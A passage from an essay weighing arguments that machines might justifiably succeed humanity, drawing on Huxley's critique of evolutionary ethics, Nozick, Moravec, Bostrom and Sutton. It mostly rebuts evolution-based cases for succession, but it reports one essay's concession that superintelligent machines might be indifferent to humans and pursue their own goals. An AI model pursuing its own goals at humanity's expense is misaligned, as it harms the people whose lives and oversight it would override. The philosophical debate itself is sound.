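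### From what would win to what should

The biologist Thomas Huxley, one of Darwin's most prominent defenders, warned against drawing moral conclusions from natural selection. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he pointed out that "fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends entirely on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere became much colder, the fittest there might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He also argued that evolution produced our cruel impulses as well as our kind ones, so we can't use it to decide which to follow. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by resisting what he called the cosmic process.

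Huxley later compared civilisation to a walled garden that wild plants would reclaim if the gardener stopped work. The weeds' success would not make them better than the roses, just as outlasting feldspar on Van Valen's beach does not make quartz more deserving. Similarly, if machines displaced people because they copied information faster or repaired themselves more easily, this would show only that they were better suited to the conditions.

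*The Silicon Man* defends succession but, unusually, takes up a similar problem. The essay suggests that humanity's purpose could be to act as a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then stops. But it also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred us for food, we would know why we existed, but few of us would think this gave our lives meaning. Arena's essay answers that building superintelligence is a better purpose, because such minds might discover a meaning that we can't. That depends on the machines wanting to look for one, and the essay grants that they might be indifferent to us and pursue their own goals.

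Defenders of succession have a better reply if they stop appealing to evolution. They can say that love, understanding and enjoyment make human lives valuable, that a machine civilisation could have all of them, and that it would be prejudice to call such a civilisation worthless because its members were made of silicon. They can also apply Huxley's argument to our attachment to our own bodies and species. Evolution gave us that attachment, so it may be no better guide to what is good than the success of machines is. Moravec argues similarly when he calls the fear of death, in someone with a recent backup, an "evolutionary hangover".

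This is a good reason to think that a world without people could still contain much of value. But evolution also shaped our love and curiosity, so if its influence discredits our attachment to people, it casts doubt on these too. The reply also requires evidence that the machines would have experiences, since the competitors Bostrom describes might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them grow. Even if machine lives would be well worth creating, it doesn't follow that machines should replace people who are already here, just as a couple's hope of having a happy second child doesn't justify abandoning their first.

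Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary would meet part of this objection. Suppose machines with rich inner lives existed, and people freely chose to have so few children that each generation was half the size of the last. Eight billion people would become fewer than 1,000 after 23 generations, or about 650 years, without anyone being killed or coerced. Someone who thinks this would still be a loss must value the continuing human community for its own sake, as well as the rights and happiness of the people alive at any one time.
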